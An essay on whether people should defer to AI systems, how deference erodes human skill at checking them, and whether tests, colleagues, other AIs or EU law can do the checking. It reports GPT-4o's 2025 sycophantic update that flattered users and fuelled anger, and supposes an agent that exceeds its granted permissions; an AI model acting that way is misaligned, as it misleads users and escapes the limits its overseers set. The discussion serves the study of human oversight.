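In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner can end up with no skill even though each step she took was sensible by the standard she was using. Philosophers have argued at length about that standard, but they have mostly not asked how following it changes a person.

### The track-record argument

Raz supports preemption with an argument from the authority's track record. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey quotes this argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) in order to attack it. Suppose a person makes up her own mind each time and then gives some extra weight to the authority's side. When the extra weight decides the question, she makes as few mistakes as the authority, but when her own view still wins, she makes as many as before.

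In the earlier invented example, a user gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right alone and an AI gets 90% right. If she decides a fifth of the questions herself, and can't tell which ones she is better at, she gets 88% right overall (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80), two points less than if she always deferred to the AI.

Zagzebski also cites experiments on guessing, which Lackey describes too. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next colour. Rats predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green only about 75% of the time. They should be right only 62.5% of the time, because the rest of their guesses are red, which is correct just 25% of the time.

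The argument is especially persuasive when someone's own judgement is biased. Lackey imagines a person who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own, her bias may also affect how she weighs them.

### Objections and replies

Lackey finds the argument intuitive but denies that it supports preemption. A person could weigh an authority's judgement against her own reasons, find it weightier every time, and be right as often as someone who set her own reasons aside. Lackey doesn't discuss skill, which the two approaches affect differently. A radiologist who studies each scan before signing the tool's finding is as accurate as one who signs without looking, but she also gets some practice at reading scans.

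Lackey also suggests policies that should do better than constant deference, such as following the authority except when one knows it is wrong or finds its claim highly doubtful. The user in the invented example is right in only 8 of every 26 disagreements with the AI, so these policies help her only if the claims she finds highly doubtful are mostly ones the AI got wrong. Anyone could spot the error in Zagzebski's example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, but it is harder to tell when the AI has misread a scan that looks ordinary.

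Zagzebski responds to the pills example by arguing that an outrageous claim can count against the belief that the speaker is an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what he already knows about pills, and preemption requires him to set that knowledge aside. *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption. It argues that a layperson shouldn't reject an expert's judgement merely because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true, but that preemption still allows him to reject some of them.

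Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy raise a different objection, which Lange takes up. Preemption requires people to detach their beliefs from their own reasons and base them on the authority alone. Suppose the radiologist sees a ragged shadow and the tool flags the same spot. She has two good reasons to believe there is a tumour, but she may rely only on the tool's flag. If the hospital later found the tool to be faulty, her belief would have no support, even though she had seen the shadow herself. Lange thinks the problem is worse with AI. People can usually reconstruct some of a human expert's reasoning, but many AI systems return only a verdict, so a user who gives up her own reasons gets none to replace them.

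Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*, defend a limited form of preemption without relying on track records. Some evidence removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a red-looking wall can no longer go by how it looks, though the wall may well be red. Constantin and Grundmann argue that learning what an authority believes has a similar effect on a layperson. She now has reason to think that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so, so she should stop relying on it directly. This partly answers Jäger and Dormandy, because setting a reason aside matters less if the authority has already taken it into account. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends the argument against several objections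 and concludes that people can rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

Whether it is rational to defer to an AI depends largely on what the system has evaluated. The scan-reading tool has processed the same image as the radiologist, but not the patient's remark that she fell off a ladder last week. Lange warns that users may wrongly assume that a successful AI has already taken their own reasons into account.

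Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks the track-record argument can't establish it. Raz's example was a decision about whether to sell some shares, where not deciding amounts to not selling. Someone deciding what to believe has a third option, which is to suspend judgement. In the invented example, the user and the AI agree on 74 questions in 100 and are both right on 72 of those. If she suspends judgement whenever they disagree, she makes 2 mistakes in 100 instead of the AI's 10, but leaves 26 questions unanswered. That would be a bad policy in a quiz but possibly a good one in a clinic that can order another test. She can follow it only if she still forms her own view, since otherwise she won't know when they disagree.

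Keren bases his own case for preemption partly on the nature of trust. Parents who trust a babysitter see her trustworthiness as a reason not to install cameras all over the house. Likewise, someone who trusts an expert has a reason not to go through all the evidence as a precaution. Keeping up a skill in case an AI system gets worse is a precaution of this kind, but it doesn't wrong the software the way cameras might wrong a babysitter.

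### When skill changes

Raz assumes that the person's rate of mistakes when she acts on her own judgment "remains unchanged". That is fair if she is choosing how to handle next week's cases. It may be false over several years, because how often she follows the authority now can affect how well she judges later.

Lackey comes close to this problem when she says that someone who rejects an authority after relying on it for a long time faces "epistemic catastrophe". The person has ignored other evidence, missed chances to hear opposing views, and failed to draw the inferences she would have drawn by thinking the matter over. Lackey is describing lost evidence, some of which a person could collect again by reading, whereas a lost skill would probably take longer to replace.

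Suppose an update cuts the accuracy of the AI in the invented example to 70%. By Raz's normal justification thesis, a user who is still 80% accurate should stop deferring. But the AI still meets the thesis's condition for a user whose accuracy has fallen to 65% after years of deferring.

The AI passes because the user's own judgment has become worse. At the start, it had to be right more than 80% of the time to deserve her deference, and now it has to be right only more than 65% of the time. If she declined until she was guessing, an AI that was right 51% of the time would be accurate enough. Placani doubts that people can meet Raz's knowability condition, but meeting it wouldn't solve this problem. The user at 65% could know exactly how accurate she and the AI are, and she would still have reason to defer.

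Zagzebski's second test, which asks whether a belief would survive the person's own later reflection, has a similar weakness. Lackey objects that someone raised among white supremacists may reflect as carefully as she can and still accept the group's teachings, because the group has shaped the beliefs she relies on when she reflects. An AI can have a milder version of this effect without teaching its user anything false. As the user's skill fades, she finds fewer faults in the AI's answers, so more of them survive her reflection.

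Keren gives an example similar to the case of the user at 65%. Al is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student, is only slightly less likely to be. Al has no better method than believing Sue, but Keren denies that this justifies his belief. He thinks an act can be justified just by being the best one available, but a belief can't. An AI that is right 70% of the time is a better source than Sue. Still, the distinction suggests that the user may be right to act on the AI's answers and wrong to believe them outright. If she has to sign the report today, she should sign what the AI found, with about 70% confidence, and look for help. She can do that only if she knows that the AI's accuracy has dropped to 70%.

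### The price of practice

While the AI is good, a user who keeps up her own skill gets fewer questions right. Suppose she has to decide a fifth of the questions herself to stay 80% accurate, and would fall to 65% if she always deferred. The table shows how many questions she gets right under each policy, assuming she notices at once when the AI gets worse and then does whatever is best for her.

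| Policy | While the AI is 90% accurate | While the AI is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Decides a fifth of the questions herself | 88% | 80% |
| Always defers | 90% | 70% |

Practice loses her 2 points while the AI is good and gains her 10 while the AI is bad. If the AI is bad for a share q of the time, practice gives her a net gain when 10q is more than 2(1 − q). This happens when q is more than a sixth, or two months a year.

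The result depends on how quickly she notices. Until she does, she still decides only a fifth of the questions and gets 72% right, which is 2 points better than if she had always deferred. If she takes half of the bad period to notice, her average gain is 6 points, and practice is worthwhile only if the AI is bad at least a quarter of the time. If she never notices, the AI has to be bad at least half the time.

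Whether practice is worthwhile also depends on how much of it she needs. If deciding a tenth of the questions herself were enough, she would lose 1 point, and practice would be worthwhile if the AI were bad more than an eleventh of the time. If she had to decide half of them, she would lose 5 points, and the AI would have to be bad more than a third of the time. Nobody has measured how much practice radiologists need. The Polish endoscopists still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway, though perhaps for other reasons.

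A sixth of the time is two months a year, so a hospital with good reason to expect its tool to fail for no more than a week or two each year should, on these figures, let the skill lapse. However, the calculation counts all mistakes equally, and the mistakes a failing tool makes might be worse than the ones a radiologist makes while practising. Practising also lowers accuracy by 2 points only if her own answers decide what happens. If she commits to an answer and then follows the AI's, practising takes extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

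When her answers do count, two in every hundred patients get a wrong reading now so that other patients will get a better one later if the tool fails. Doctors already accept something similar when they let trainees learn on real patients.

### Which comparison should count?

The user at 65% should defer to the AI if she compares it with herself as she is now, but not if she compares it with the person she would have been if she had not deferred. She could also compare whole policies, such as ten years of deferring with ten years of regular practice.

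One reason to judge the user's deference by her current ability is that today's patient needs the best reading available today. A surgeon with an injured hand should let a colleague operate, even if he would otherwise have been the better surgeon and hurt his hand through his own carelessness. Many philosophers also think that what it is rational for a person to believe depends only on the evidence she has now. On a "time-slice" view of rationality, a person's earlier and later selves have no more bearing on what is rational for her now than other people do. By this reasoning, the user is not irrational to defer today, even if she was foolish for years.

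But judging people only by their current abilities would also excuse a guardian who never let a child learn to read and then pointed out, truthfully, that she needs someone to read to her. His argument fails when we compare the child with the reader she would have become. The same comparison helps in judging a hospital that gave its staff no time to practise. It is a bad guide to what the user should do now, because if she acts as though she still got 80% right, she will get 65% right instead of 70%. It also depends on how good someone would have been, which is especially hard to estimate for a trainee who has never worked without AI.

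If we compare policies, the decision to judge is the one she made on the first day, when she still had her skill. This weakens the point about present evidence. Her evidence that day included whatever people knew about skills fading without use, so even if rationality depends only on present evidence, she should have taken her own likely decline into account. Raz's thesis allows this reading, because its test is whether a person does better by accepting an authority's directives as binding, which she does over a range of cases and not just once. And if the hospital employs her partly to catch the tool's mistakes, the reasons that apply to her include staying able to catch them.

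The difficulty is that she decides scan by scan instead of choosing a policy. A single deferral has no measurable effect on her skill, and it gives that patient the better reading, so on almost every scan she has more reason to defer than to practise. Smokers face the same problem with each cigarette. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, raises a related puzzle about following the law and compares it with an old dispute in utilitarianism. Even if a rule does better than every other rule, it doesn't follow that each act under the rule is right.

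The comparisons conflict less if we separate her belief about a scan from her decision about how to spend her working week. If she knows the AI is more accurate than she is, and she has no special information about the scan, she should go by the AI's finding. Whether to spend time maintaining her skill at reading scans is a practical decision about the coming years, and she would be wrong to consider only the next scan. So her way of working can be irrational even if each of her beliefs is rational.

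Losing the skill doesn't by itself show that she chose badly. If the tool almost never failed, deferring could have been the right policy throughout. If she had good reason to expect long failures that only she would catch, deferring was the wrong policy from the start, even though she could not have pointed to any scan on which she should not have deferred.

### Lange's four exceptions

Lange hopes people can defer in a way that protects their skill. Under the exact version of his total evidence view, a user should defer by default but withhold or reconsider her deference if any of four conditions holds.

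| Lange's condition | Example for the radiologist | What she needs in order to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which the AI was validated | The patient is a child, and the developers tested the tool on adults | The tool's documentation in a clear case, her own skill in a subtle one |
| There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The tool keeps missing tumours in one part of the lung | Biopsy results, or her own skill where there are none |
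| A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | A colleague reads the scan differently | A colleague who can still read scans well |
| She has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider | The patient's recent fall might explain a shadow | The knowledge that a fall can cause such a shadow |

Lange says that this approach limits the loss of expertise, because experts have to remain active enough to notice when one of the conditions holds. But the fact that his rule works only if its users stay skilled doesn't guarantee that following it will keep them skilled.

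When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, as she would under preemption. Suppose one of them holds for 5 scans in 100. If she studies every scan closely to find those 5, she gets plenty of practice, but the tool saves her little time, and a busy hospital may not accept that for long. If she waits for something to catch her attention, she practises on only a few scans. The radiologist was already working this way a year after her tool arrived.

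As the user loses skill, she also has good reason to trust her objections less. In the invented example, the AI stays 90% accurate. When the user is 80% accurate, she has about two mistaken disagreements with it for every correct one. When she is 65% accurate, she has nearly five. If she learns this, it is sensible for her to raise fewer objections, but she may then dismiss a reason that the AI had failed to consider.

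Lange is more convincing about what AI systems would need to deserve deference. He thinks few current systems easily qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to detect when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging tools can come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. A tool that warned the radiologist about images from an unfamiliar scanner would make Lange's rule easier to follow by reducing the skill she needs, but it wouldn't preserve the skill she has.

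Lackey would go further and have people treat every expert as an advisor, weighing the expert's testimony as jurors weigh that of an expert witness. An advisor gives reasons and answers questions, so the person advised is more likely to understand the matter afterwards. Treating an AI this way could help a user stay skilled if its explanations are good and she works through them. It would help less with a system that only draws a box around a spot on an image.

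A professional who defers may also be unable to explain the judgment to the person it affects. In one of Lackey's examples, Matilda, an oncologist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague told her so in a hurried conversation. She hasn't seen the test results or heard the colleague's reasons. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but thinks she shouldn't simply assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it. A radiologist who signs an AI tool's finding without studying the scan is in much the same position. Matilda could still read the test results, but after years of signing findings this way, the radiologist might be unable to explain the scan to the patient even after studying it.

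### Deference as a habit

Quigley writes about citizens and laws, but his alternative to Raz also fits the way many people use AI. He thinks people should obey an authority's directives out of habit, rather than deliberate about each one or let it settle the matter. The habit is automatic and trainable, but gives way when something unusual happens, just as most commuters take their usual road without thinking until they see roadworks ahead. Once the habit gives way, people can consider any reason, including those Raz would exclude.

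Quigley is mainly concerned with mistakes that Raz's theory handles badly. Raz lets people disregard an authority's mistake if it is so clear that they needn't reason about it, and otherwise expects them to obey. Quigley points to "suspicious" cases in between, where a person sees that something may be wrong but would have to think further to be sure. In early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were of little use to the general public, while officials wanted to save them for medical staff. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, pointed out in the *New York Times* that this was inconsistent, and the agency changed its advice the following month. Under a rule of deferring on everything outside one's own field, she would have had to accept the original advice.

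Quigley answers the track-record argument in the same way. Raz assumes the person has no other relevant information about the case, but sometimes she does. To guard against her own bias, she can require more confidence before she goes against the authority, perhaps 75% instead of 51%. If her confidence is a fair guide to her accuracy, she will then be right in most cases where she makes an exception.

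The habit of deferring works only if something interrupts it at the right time. Anyone can see roadworks, and people didn't need medical training to see the problem with the advice on masks. A radiologist might notice, without any skill at reading scans, that her tool had given two different findings for the same image. But most wrong findings look like right ones. When she regularly read scans herself, she stopped at a scan because something looked odd to her, and as her skill declines, fewer scans will look odd.

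Quigley compares his habit to skill at tennis, since good players hit most of their shots without deliberating. But a tennis player still practises tennis when she hits a shot out of habit. The radiologist's habit is signing, which gives her no practice at reading scans.

He also describes a feedback loop that he regards as a benefit. The better a government is, the less often its citizens have reason to interrupt their habit of obeying, so the habit becomes more stable and the state runs more smoothly. If people also lose the ability to notice bad directives, this loop becomes much like the one in which the learner delegates more as her skill falls. Quigley warns that a habit of obedience can become too entrenched, and he thinks people have a general reason to break bad habits. But someone who has lost the skill to spot mistakes will find it hard to tell that her habit has become a bad one.

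His account helps more with the problem that no single scan seems worth practising on. He holds that keeping up a good habit is itself a reason to act on it, whatever the merits of the particular case, because how people act now affects how they choose later. He is thinking of the habit of obeying the law, but the point applies equally to judging for oneself. Suppose the radiologist makes a habit of reading every fifth scan before she opens the tool's finding. Today's fifth scan may look routine, and she may be right that she would learn nothing from it. She still has a reason to read it first, because skipping it makes her more likely to skip the next one.

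## Can tests, other experts or other AI systems do the checking instead?

Most people rely on things they don't check carefully themselves. Few shoppers redo their calculator's sums, and few patients can tell whether their doctor's diagnosis is right. They are still right to rely on both, because manufacturers test calculators, while medical schools, licensing boards and colleagues assess doctors. If others can check AI systems in the same way, users could let their own checking ability lapse without much risk.

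Ibrahim and colleagues consider this argument for calculators. They suggest that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They think language models are different because the models are not yet reliably right across the subjects people use them for, and relying on them could weaken broad abilities, such as critical reasoning, that people need to evaluate any information.

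A good record doesn't guarantee that a tool will stay reliable. The radiologist's tool became unreliable when the hospital bought a new scanner. Leaving the checking to others is safest when the tool stays the same, its task is narrow, its errors are easy to see, and the people who check it don't depend on it.

| | Does it stay the same? | Is the task narrow? | Do errors show? | Who can check it independently? |
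|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | Usually, for instance on a bank statement | Anyone with a pencil or another calculator |
| Doctor | Mostly, and decline tends to be slow | No | Some do, often late | Other doctors |
| Scan-reading tool | Until an update or a new scanner | Yes | Late, and mainly in patients who have biopsies | Radiologists who can still read alone |
| General chatbot | Until the company changes the model | No | It depends on the question | It depends on the question |

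Outside checking can work even when not every condition holds. Doctors' work is broad and their errors can stay hidden, but a patient can ask a second doctor who reached her judgement without consulting the first. The scan-reading tool has a narrower job than any doctor, but the people best able to check it may be the same ones who are getting used to signing its findings.

Outside checkers also solve only part of the problem. They can warn the radiologist that her tool now reads 80 scans in 100 correctly, down from 95. But if she now gets only 70 right alone, the warning doesn't help her read the next scan, unless the hospital can go back to the old scanner or the vendor can repair the tool. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a conference paper, makes a related point using the example of an electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronic devices. It argues that people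 should keep the skills that make up their autonomy, such as making informed decisions about their own lives. Some skills may therefore be worth keeping even if somebody else checks the AI perfectly.

### Tests

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

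OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Before the release, staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. They also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

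Users' approval was a poor test for this fault because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. So approval probably helped cause the fault, and OpenAI then took more approval as a sign that the update was good.

The expert testers noticed something nobody had set out to measure, which is some evidence that skilled people add to what tests can find. But it is one case, picked out with hindsight. To judge how useful such hunches are, we would also need to know how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

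The episode also partly supports the calculator argument. Individual users didn't have to work out what was wrong, because the company watched early use, read feedback and withdrew the update within days. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. But many people can recognise flattery after reading a few conversations. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at spotting dangerous combinations of medicines, it might have passed the same tests and drawn far fewer complaints.

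Rare faults are hard to test for even when people know what to look for. To be 95% sure that a tool gets fewer than one case in a thousand wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a mistake, and has to start again after an update. Mitchell and colleagues argue that because developers build AI agents to be flexible, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that might go wrong. They also argue that thorough testing would cost more than most organisations using agents can afford.

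Someone also has to check the test. The research organisation Epoch AI measures AI systems with FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right, but said people would review the problems thoroughly before it published new scores. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the review resulted in 135 problems being corrected and 12 removed in June, a total of 42% of the set.

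If each fatal error meant the recorded answer was wrong, a solver who never made a mistake would have scored only about two-thirds before the correction. Anyone who saw only the score would have blamed the solver. People who can't do research mathematics have to trust such scores, and they could not have noticed that the answer key was at fault.

### Other experts

A group of colleagues can check a shared tool much faster than one of them can. In the earlier invented example, a user who was right 80% of the time needed about sixteen days to notice that the AI had become less accurate than she was. Sixteen such users who pooled their disagreements with the AI could notice in one day. Pooling can make up for some lost skill, since 73 users who are right only 65% of the time could also notice in a day. But pooling doesn't help if they all copy the AI's answers. And if they all lose skill over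 the same years, their disagreements with the AI will rise just as they would if the AI had become worse.

One skilled person can also protect many others. Suppose a user gets 2 fewer answers right in every 100 because she practises, but practising lets her notice at once when the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, and her warning gets the old version back. Everyone who uses the AI then gets 20 more answers right in every 100 for as long as the fault would otherwise have lasted. If she is the only user, her practice is worthwhile when the AI would otherwise be faulty more than a tenth of the time. With 100 users, that threshold falls to a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year.

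So a profession can manage with far fewer checkers than it has members. But each member has to put in all the time and effort for her own practice, while almost all of the benefit goes to others. If everyone leaves the checking to colleagues, it may not get done.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) analyses the same kind of problem in a mathematical model of learning. To make good decisions, people in the model need both general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge. Someone who works on a case learns about it and also adds a little to what the community knows, but she considers only her own benefit when she decides how much effort to put in. Good AI advice on the case makes her effort less valuable to her, so she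 puts in less and the community learns less.

The community's general knowledge, X, is the precision of its best estimate, which means one divided by the variance of that estimate. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + λE) + Σ²

E is the sum of everyone's effort, and λ is how much the community learns from a unit of effort. The last term, Σ², stands for changes in the world, such as new diseases, that make old knowledge less useful.

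Suppose, using invented figures, that X is 5, effort adds 5 in each period, and Σ² is 0.1. Then X stays at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI halves people's effort and they cut it no further, X settles at about 3.9. In the model, an estimate is good enough if it is within one unit of the truth, and the chance of getting such an estimate falls only modestly, from about 97% to 95%.

But people do cut their effort further, because studying a case is worth less when they have less general knowledge to apply to it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can continue until no general knowledge is left, even though the AI's advice on particular cases is as accurate as ever. This happens only if effort is very sensitive to its payoff. With their formula for the burden of effort, a 10% drop in the payoff must reduce effort by more than about a third. If people respond less sharply, a better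 AI still lowers the level at which general knowledge settles, but not to zero.

Nobody has established that people respond this sharply. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out that the original paper doesn't estimate the response, and that professional norms, curiosity or duty may keep people working on cases. They say people might also spend the time they save on harder problems, which would add to general knowledge. They also criticise the assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of the model, and some general knowledge then survives even in the worst outcome.

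The model also leaves out checking, since its AI never gets worse and its users know how accurate the AI is. The model is still relevant to the radiologist's problem because people who check AI also rely on shared knowledge. If a few radiologists work out why images from a new scanner look odd and publish what they find, radiologists elsewhere can recognise the same problem. When fewer people do this work, everyone who checks AI has less of that knowledge to use.

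Programmers may already be sharing less of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This doesn't prove that programmers know less, because the same reasoning may have moved into private chats and company wikis. But that move could itself make checking harder, because a programmer who doubts an AI's answer can look up an old public discussion of the problem but not somebody else's conversation with a chatbot.

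#### When juniors never learn

Veterans who can read scans without AI will retire, and the profession needs juniors to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues summarise a 2025 model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks, which interrupts how experts pass on tacit knowledge to novices. Their own model treats each generation separately, and Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations would change that model's main results about stability.

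Experts who trained before the tool arrived would slow the loss of skill. Suppose radiologists work for thirty years, their ages are evenly spread, and no one who joins from now on learns to read a scan without the tool. If the older radiologists keep their skill, half of the profession can still check the tool after fifteen years, but nobody can after thirty. As long as the tool stayed accurate, no one could detect this change from patients' results.

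This outcome isn't inevitable. In one small comparison, Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI did well without it, but they had still examined the bowel themselves while training. The result may not apply to trainees who only sign off on the AI's findings.

### Other AI systems

An AI-assisted review of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark flagged errors that its creators had missed, which is encouraging for checking by AI. It may also have made the human part of the work easier, because people can often confirm a mistake they couldn't find themselves once they are told where it is. But people who examine only what an AI has flagged won't find the errors it missed. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review, which for research problems requires people who can do mathematics at that level.

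A second AI is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a scan-reading tool gets 10 scans in 100 wrong, and a second AI catches 80% of mistakes of every kind, leaving 2 wrong findings. Now suppose that both systems learned from similar scans, and that 5 of the 10 mistakes come from a gap in those scans. The second AI misses all 5 of these and catches 4 of the other 5, leaving 6 wrong findings. A third AI with the same gap would reduce the number to about 5, but adding more such AIs could never bring it below 5.

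The new scanner could easily cause such mistakes. If none of the systems had been trained on images like the new scanner's, they might all misread the same scans, and a doctor who saw three AI systems agree would be more confident than she should be. Systems with different training data and designs are better checks on one another, but a buyer may not know how different they are.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason not to leave all the checking to one system. It models AI systems that combine many people's beliefs. In the model, replacing specialised systems, which draw on a particular topic or on people close by, with a single global system makes people learn less well about at least one thing. This is a theorem about learning and doesn't measure how well AI systems catch errors, but a hospital faces a similar choice between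 a specialised checker and a general one.

Someone also has to check whether the AI judge is any good. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether they involved overreliance, and counted an incident only if all three models agreed. Requiring agreement guards against one model's mistakes, but two of the models came from OpenAI and all three had identical instructions, so they could still have misapplied the definition of overreliance in the same way. So it mattered that one of the researchers validated the ratings against human judgement. This was possible because people can read an incident report and decide whether someone relied on an AI without enough checking. In a field where nobody had kept the skill to make such judgements, nobody could check an AI judge this way.

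A second AI judge could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second. An outside test can end this chain without an expert. If a program crashes, for example, the judge was wrong to approve it. Without such a test, the chain has to end with a person who can assess the work, as Hardwig said of chains of human experts.

People's loss of skill could also affect AI judges trained on their feedback. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which companies train AI systems on feedback from the people who oversee them. If overseers approve bad work because they no longer notice its faults, the next system may learn that such work is acceptable. An AI judge trained on those approvals would tend to pass the same bad work. Users' ratings probably had a similar effect on GPT-4o, although the cause there was that people liked flattery, not that they had lost skill.

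### If AI keeps getting better

AI might improve so quickly that human checkers no longer add anything. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* illustrates the pace with scores on GPQA, a test with doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts answer about 65% correctly. The best GPT-4 result was 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. A person who gets 65% right will rarely correct a system that gets 94% right, and may do harm by trying.

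For some tasks, this argument is sound. The radiologist made the results worse when she overrode her tool at random, and people rely on calculators without checking them. But a score on GPQA measures capability, which is what a system can do. A system's capability can improve more than its reliability, which is how consistently it does what people want, within the limits they have set, including on cases unlike those in the test.

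A company might train an agent that scores higher than its predecessor on tests like GPQA but sometimes exceeds the permissions its users have given it. Greater capability wouldn't remove this fault and could make it more serious, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it does so.

Tests might still catch such a fault before release if they cover the behaviour that goes wrong, which OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did not. So even if AI keeps improving, someone has to check it, but a company may be able to do some of this without relying on users.

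A more accurate system can also leave more errors to find, because people give it more to do. An AI that gets 95% of 100 tasks right makes 5 mistakes, while a successor that gets 99% of 1,000 tasks right makes 10. Longer tasks are also more likely to contain a mistake. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

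People can reasonably stop checking a tool if it has done one narrow job accurately for years, it doesn't change, and they would notice any errors. Stopping is much less reasonable when each new version can do things the previous one couldn't, because the old record is then little evidence of how well the tool does the new tasks.

### The human checker in European law

European law still relies on people to check certain automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, as a loan refusal might. According to the article published by the World Economic Forum, regulators don't accept a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

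Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it, among other things. They add that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this each time they make a decision.

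In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The radiologist's tool would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

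The oversight rules for such products could also become narrower. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows a new paragraph that allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 for some products, but only where product law protects people at least as well and the limit doesn't reduce the Act's overall protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects.

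Article 4 covers AI systems more generally, and the Omnibus weakened it. Companies that provide or use AI previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators said a strict duty didn't suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones.

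Even the old Article 4 would have done little for the radiologist's skill. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. She could learn how scan-reading tools fail and still be unable to find a tumour that her own tool had missed.

The World Economic Forum article argues that Articles 4 and 14 largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and what machines can do. Legislators can ensure that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when to. According to the article, regulators have a similar weakness, because the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

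The GDPR's standard for human review comes closest to addressing lost skill, because it covers what the reviewer knows as well as whether there is a reviewer. A bank might meet it by having an experienced loan officer review the software's decisions. If she then approves nearly everything the software proposes for ten years, the bank may no longer meet the standard, even though she still has the same job and follows the same procedures.

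## What keeps the ability to check alive, and what does it cost?

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a Vietnamese news article on deskilling among doctors, describes several proposals but adds that no clinical trial has shown that any strategy prevents deskilling. The proposals have different aims. Practising without AI, for instance, maintains skill at a task but doesn't tell anyone how good they still are at it.

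### Regular work without AI

Airlines have the longest experience of asking people to do part of their work without automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed accidents, incidents and normal flights and found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert, therefore encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low and use automation when it was high. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), a bulletin issued that April by Europe's regulator, also made only recommendations.

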